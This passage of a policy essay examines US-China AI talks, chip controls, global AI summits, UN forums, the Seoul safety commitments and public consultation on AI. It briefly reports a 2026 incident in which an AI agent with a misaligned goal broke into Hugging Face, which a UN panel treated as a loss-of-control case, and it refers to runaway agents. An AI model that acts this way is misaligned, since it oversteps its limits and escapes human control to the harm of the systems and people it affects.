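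Sceptics suspect that Beijing is talking to gain time. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which China pleads that it is behind and wins concessions. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration, which Washington now believes disadvantaged American companies. Remler said only that the Trump administration should approach the talks with "clear-eyed expectations". A country that is behind benefits from delay if its rival slows down during the talks, but the United States has not promised to slow down, and it tightened its chip controls during the talks. The suspicion is more plausible if Beijing's aim is to prevent further controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needs to stop the "spiral" of restrictions, and that Trump is Xi's best hope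 of doing so.

China may suspect the United States of setting a trap. An agreement to stop at today's level of AI would leave the United States permanently ahead, so China could naturally ask why the leading country had suddenly become worried about the dangers. The incident channel does not justify this suspicion, because it limits nobody's AI, but a later proposal to slow down might. Americans are suspicious too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described colleagues who can't believe that China is concentrating on practical applications, and who wonder whether it has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

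The size of America's lead over China helps explain both positions. Chan thinks Trump feels free to approve the talks because he is confident in that lead, while McGuire notes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The moratorium model similarly predicts that a joint pause is more likely to suit the leader than the laggard.

### Chip controls on the day of the summit

On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The limits took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent, whose department had helped draft the limits, sat beside Trump at the meeting.

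Chips had never been part of the AI dialogue, so Washington did not break a promise with the new rules. The rules also followed allegations of chip smuggling, so their timing may have had more to do with politics in Washington than with sending Beijing a message. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that China's commerce ministry nevertheless called the rules an attempt to suppress the country's AI. On 4 December the foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

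How much should this reduce China's trust? Suppose Beijing had put the chance that Washington would keep to a joint slowdown at 40%. An American government that meant to race would very probably restrict chips, say 90% of the time. One that was willing to slow down might do so too, perhaps 60% of the time, because a longer lead would give it more room to be careful. By the formula used earlier for costly signals, Beijing's estimate should fall to

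0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 31%.

With these invented numbers, the controls damage trust somewhat but don't destroy it. Agreeing to an incident channel would repair little of the damage, since a government that meant to race would want the channel too. Beijing's behaviour is consistent with a modest loss. It protested and threatened countermeasures, but it still received Trump warmly and promised more cooperation on AI.

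The controls may do more lasting harm to transparency. They have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. Anews reports that Alibaba is training its next model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips. When Chinese developers bought American chips or rented them abroad, sales records and data-centre operators could give Washington some idea of how much computing power they had. If they train on Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, Washington will find their computing power much harder to estimate, and any future agreement to slow down would depend on knowing it.

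## Summits, networks and UN forums: who takes part and what results

The United States and China negotiated their incident channel alone, although a runaway AI agent could just as easily shut down a hospital in Nairobi or Lima. Most governments have no frontier developer and no part in those talks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's figures showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Supporters of wider forums want other countries, researchers and civil society to have a say too, both for fairness and because they hope outsiders could make the race less dangerous.

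### What outsiders could add

Participants from outside the race know things that the rivals don't. In 2025 a group of government AI institutes, led by Singapore's, tested the safeguards of AI models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that they were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Without such tests, a developer in San Francisco might have learned this only after its model had done harm in Kenya.

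A country with no company in the race gains little from any particular side winning but would suffer in a disaster like everyone else. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a country's enmity towards either side would be close to zero. It therefore has good reason to press both rivals to be careful and may be able to mediate between them. In April 1962, eight countries outside the Cold War alliances proposed a compromise on how to verify compliance with a nuclear test ban. Both superpowers accepted it as a basis for talks, then disagreed about whether it made inspections compulsory. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, had a similar role in mind when he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few powers don't control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

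Wide participation can also make limits more legitimate. When leading companies negotiate their own limits, others suspect them of protecting their market. Jack Dorsey and the chairman of the FTC both voiced this suspicion in 2026. A developer outside the leading group would have less excuse for ignoring limits that its own government had helped to write.

Outsiders may have the most influence as customers. In November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to enter a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If buyers' governments went further and shut out any developer that raced, reducing its payoff by 1.5, the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section would change. Racing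 alone would yield 3.5 instead of 5, and mutual racing 0.5 instead of 2. Since both sides get 4 by slowing together, the game would become a stag hunt, in which each side would slow if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do so.

Such a threat works only if governments are prepared to do without the best AI, but most are asking for more access to AI. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, identifies universal access to AI as the recurring theme of countries' statements at the UN in July.

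### What a bigger room costs

Agreement gets harder as more governments take part, because each one can object. If each government independently had a 1% chance of rejecting a clause, ten governments would all accept it 90% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only 14% of the time. Likewise, if each independently had a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with ten governments and 86% with 193. Real governments vote in blocs, which makes agreement easier than in this example, but negotiators still tend to remove whatever anyone might reject.

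The UN and Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close, dpa-AFX reports, he announced a call from Bridgetown for states "to begin discussions" on a framework, in wording that set no deadline.

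Broad agreement is also slow. The UN's members committed to a global dialogue on AI in September 2024, and it first met 22 months later. The leading American AI developers usually trail one another by much less time than that.

Large meetings favour delegations with enough staff to follow them. In the second week of July 2026, the UN dialogue, another UN summit on AI and a week-long forum on the information society overlapped in Geneva. Unlike large ministries, which could send specialists to each, small countries' diplomats had to choose which to attend.

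People are also less candid in public. At a private meeting whose participants Tanner and colleagues don't name, speakers described China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization as more about optics than clear commitments, a criticism a diplomat would be unlikely to make in a UN plenary.

### The main forums compared

| Forum | Members | Topics | What stays private | Output | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
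| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries, the EU, companies and experts | Extreme risks | Most discussions | Declaration; plans for safety institutes and a scientific report | Seoul summit |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Similar, still small | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Leaders' discussions | Company commitments; plan for a network of institutes | Safety frameworks due by Paris |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 100 countries and many companies and nonprofits | Public benefit, jobs and investment | Leaders' discussions | Statement that about 60 countries signed | No formal review of the Seoul promises |
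| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Broader still, with a large public programme | Access and development | Leaders' discussions | Declaration with about 90 backers; company promises on usage data and multilingual tests | Geneva summit |
| Geneva summit, June 2027 | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Innovation and trust | Not yet known | A joint declaration is the aim | United Arab Emirates, 2028 |
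| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Methods of testing AI | Sensitive test details | Joint tests and shared methods | Regular technical work |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Evidence on benefits and risks | Drafting | Annual reports and short briefs | Term ends February 2029 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members and other organisations | Access, safety, rights and cooperation | Little; many statements are online | Co-chairs' summary | New York, May 2027 |
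| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies that choose to report | How developers manage risks | Whatever companies leave out | Published answers to common questions | Updated May 2026 |
| Partnership on AI | Companies, nonprofits, media and universities | Responsible development and use | Working discussions | Guidance and case studies | Members apply it voluntarily |

The summits grew as their focus moved away from extreme risks. The next will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that the hosts want a joint declaration that the following summit can develop further.

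The network of institutes has also changed its emphasis. It launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Members promised to share findings "as appropriate", so each can decide what to withhold. Thurnherr warns that if institutes share so much that they all adopt the same methods, they may miss the same problems. China, which has its own group of safety institutions, wasn't among the founding members.

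The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 said that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late once the evidence is clear (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies, to avoid politicising the evidence. In September the panel published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable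 agents (United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)).

The Hiroshima framework began as a G7 project in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run it since February 2025, and the first 20 organisations to report ranged from OpenAI to the Japanese telecoms group KDDI. They all answer the same questions, which makes their practices easier to compare, but they don't have to prove their answers. The May 2026 update added more data sources. Tanner and colleagues point out that G7 leaders didn't mention the framework in the texts from their meeting a month later.

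### What became of the Seoul promises

At Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most specific promises developers have made at any of these forums. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

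By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published such a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the summit. The other nine did so afterward, several in the month of the deadline, which is good evidence that the summit made companies disclose more. The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, were not among the 12. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed a separate set of safety commitments in China.

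Keeping the promises proved harder than publishing them:

| Company | What happened after Seoul |
|---|---|
| xAI | Published a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline in May and finished the framework in August |
| Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before publishing its safety report; 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the commitments |
| OpenAI | Allowed itself in April 2025 to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
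| Anthropic | Dropped its pledge in February 2026 to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards |

OpenAI would use its exception only after confirming that the risks had changed, and it would acknowledge the decision publicly and still keep stronger safeguards than its rival. Like Anthropic's revised policy on pauses, the exception made a company's restraint depend on what its competitors did, so race pressure weakened the part of the Seoul promises that was meant to withstand it.

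A conditional promise is reasonable in a stag hunt, but the commitments gave companies no way to check whether the others were keeping their promises. The commitments named no inspector and set no penalty. A company that suspected its rivals of cheating could either trust them or write itself an exception.

The requirement to have a framework lasted better than the promise to stop. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act made frameworks mandatory for large developers, and the EU's code of practice includes a similar provision. The Seoul summit may have helped by spreading a practice that legislators could copy.

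### Who attends and who is heard

Even the attendance at the UN's first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is uncertain:

| Source | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| EJIL: Talk! | More than 4,200 | Nearly 170 |
| CADE | More than 3,000 | 163 |
| Global Network Initiative | 2,200 | More than 100 |

The middle row comes from CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, which also reports over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs gave an audience the lowest figure. The counts may differ because some include people who registered but didn't come, or who took part online. By any of these counts, the meeting was much broader than Bletchley, where only three African governments signed the declaration.

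Attending doesn't guarantee a chance to speak. The United Nations asked governments that wanted to speak to put forward a head of state, minister or other high-level representative, and other organisations to put forward a senior one. This probably favoured organisations with senior people free to travel to Geneva.

In six months of consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). At the UN, China also asked the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Many developing countries fear being left behind more than they fear an AI accident in California, so a forum that gives more of them a voice won't necessarily press the leaders in AI to slow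 down.

Both rivals have attended every summit, but they have often disagreed about the result:

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The United States has been most hostile to the UN's work. In February 2026 it forced a vote on the panel's members and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Washington still sent a White House adviser to Geneva in July. China has meanwhile begun its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed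 an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, but no Western country took part. If each rival leads its own forum, neither forum can do much to reassure the other rival.

AI companies rarely have trouble getting a hearing from governments. In June, the heads of leading developers had a working lunch with G7 leaders in France. In July, a new UN-backed commission on AI held its first meeting, attended by heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Company leaders are useful participants because only they can say what their models do and make commitments for their companies. Attending also gives them many opportunities to argue against rules.

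The Geneva summit may make this imbalance worse. Switzerland has dropped the usual meeting of heads of state and government to save money, and will ask companies to help pay for the event, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that sponsors will not be allowed undue influence. The responsible minister, Albert Rösti, wants companies to write most of their own standards. At the UN, he had spoken for about 40 countries in favour of processes that truly include all groups, and said the UN should set an example (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)).

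Before the Bletchley summit, civil society groups complained about being excluded, and more than 100 organisations signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity because it left out the workers and communities that AI affects most. Later summits included many more civil society groups, but the big decisions about AI still happened elsewhere.

### Participation washing

An organisation engages in participation washing when it consults people to look accountable while keeping every important decision to itself. Researchers who study the design of AI systems have used the term since 2020.

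Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with nonprofits and academics. The companies could cite their membership as evidence that they listened, even after the digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020. Access Now said it had seen no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on some uses of facial recognition, but the partnership would not support one.

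The Partnership on AI never claimed the power to bind its members. Supporters of its 2023 guidance on AI-generated media have published case studies of how they applied it, but those studies cover labels on synthetic images rather than the pace of frontier development. The partnership also has little to offer on trust between the two main rivals, the United States and China, because its only Chinese member, the search company Baidu, left in 2020.

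In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) examined how common the gap between principle and practice is. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the Partnership on AI, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

| | What guidance recommends or a system affects | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
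| Shifting power to affected people | 26 of 29 organisations recommend participation for this purpose | 11% gave it as a reason for involving people |
| The general public | 28% said their system affects it | 4% involved it |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% said their system affects them | 11% involved them |

Developers mostly consulted paying users, usually only when they had a prototype to show. By then managers had decided the system's purpose, and the people consulted could change little beyond details such as the interface. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

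Most respondents came from an online pool of research participants, so the survey provides little evidence about frontier developers in particular. Its findings still suggest a practical way to recognise participation washing. If people give their views only after the important choices are final, and nobody has to explain rejecting those views, the consultation is probably for show.

### Two attempts to ask the public

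In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how AI chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem. Participants read balanced briefing material, discussed it online in small groups and put questions to experts. They answered the same survey before and after, so the researchers could see how their views had changed.

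Meta said it would use the results in developing its AI but didn't commit to following them, and outsiders can't trace any particular product decision to the forum. The Stanford lab has since begun a public deliberation on AI agents, which *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes as ongoing.

In the same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a simpler exercise whose effect is easier to trace. About 1,000 Americans voted online on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained an experimental model on them. About half of the principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model performed about as well as a comparison model and showed less social bias.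 In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

The Americans who voted in Anthropic's exercise never talked to one another, so it was closer to a poll than a deliberation. They still changed a small decision, while the much fuller discussions at Meta's forum had no effect that an outsider can identify. The difference was that Anthropic had a document it could add a sentence to. Neither company asked the public how fast it should develop AI, or how much risk of disaster it was entitled to take.

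Citizens can decide harder questions if someone in power has promised to respond to their recommendations. Ireland's parliament made that promise when it asked an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens to consider the country's abortion ban, among other subjects. In 2017 the assembly recommended changing the ban, and voters approved a change the following year. No government or frontier developer has promised to respond to citizens' recommendations on the pace of AI.

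### Matching the group to the task

Some of the costs of broad forums disappear if they don't handle secrets, and some of the weaknesses of small groups matter less if they don't write the rules. The work could divide as follows:

| Task | Suitable group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a training run has stopped | The rivals and an inspector they both accept | The evidence contains secrets, and the answer has to come quickly |
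| Warning of an escaped agent | A few technical contacts in the countries affected | Minutes or hours may matter |
| Developing tests and methods of inspection | Specialists from many countries | More languages and fewer shared blind spots |
| Defining an incident or a red line | Experts to draft, a broad forum to approve | Others have to accept the definition and apply it |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Elected governments, with citizens' assemblies to advise | The public bears the risk |

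Nuclear inspection already allows outside checks without making sensitive details public. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors keep the details of a country's reactors confidential but give their conclusions to the agency's 35-member board, which can report a violation to the UN Security Council. Most members never see the sensitive evidence, but they can judge the inspectors' record and question their methods.

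Specialists from outside the race can also prepare for an agreement before the rivals want one. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to study how to detect nuclear tests from the tremors they cause. The group spent years exchanging data and testing equipment while the superpowers continued their underground tests. When negotiators wrote a complete test ban in the 1990s, they could build on a monitoring system the group had already tried out. The AI institutes could similarly develop and try out methods of confirming that a data centre has stopped training AI models.

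The scientific panel has to combine both designs. Governments want a say in who sits on it, but its findings are useful only if readers believe that no government influenced them. Ukraine abstained in February's vote because it thought the Russian member was too close to the Russian state. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Britain urged the members to publish rules for how they use evidence and handle disagreements.

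The Global Dialogue reaches agreement more easily on broad aims. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary of the first round (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Protecting children was a prominent recurring theme, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Few governments would object to that, and neither rival would lose its place in the race by agreeing to it. But EJIL: Talk! found that countries said very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace and security.

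### Has any forum reduced race pressure?

To pass this test, a forum must lead a developer or government to keep a precaution that it would otherwise have dropped for fear of a rival, and none of the forums has clearly done so.

The government institutes that began around the Bletchley summit come closest to reducing race pressure. The American institute has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. If every close competitor submits to similar tests, none loses much ground by doing so. That should weaken the temptation to skip testing, at least among American companies. But the agreements are voluntary, and no company has said it would have tested less without them. They also don't limit how fast companies train new models.

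The Seoul commitments more clearly changed what companies publish than how they behave. Of the three developers that received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index, xAI and Mistral had signed the commitments and DeepSeek had not. This shows that signing is a poor indicator of a company's safety, though the sample is too small to show that signing made no difference.

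The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in does not seem to have led to the American and Chinese incident channel. The panel published the brief on 21 September 2026, a day after Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials and a few days before Trump and Xi approved it. Tanner and colleagues describe a private meeting in July where participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also had other causes, mainly security failures.

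Forums may still have effects that nobody can measure. For example, the race might have been faster if officials had never met at Bletchley. The Bridgetown summit's proposals could help later if states adopt them. Guterres asked for common terms, comparable assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), and an agreement to slow down would need all of these. But he leaves office at the end of December, and the Global Dialogue has only one more session under its current mandate, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

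Governments could make a summit's influence easier to test. At the Geneva summit in June, they could ask each company that signed the Seoul commitments whether it still promises to stop when it can't control a model's risks, and what it would need from its rivals to keep that promise. If several said they would stop as long as the others also stopped and let an outsider check, it would be the first time a summit had shown that the main developers are in a stag hunt, a situation in which each does best by cooperating if the others do too.
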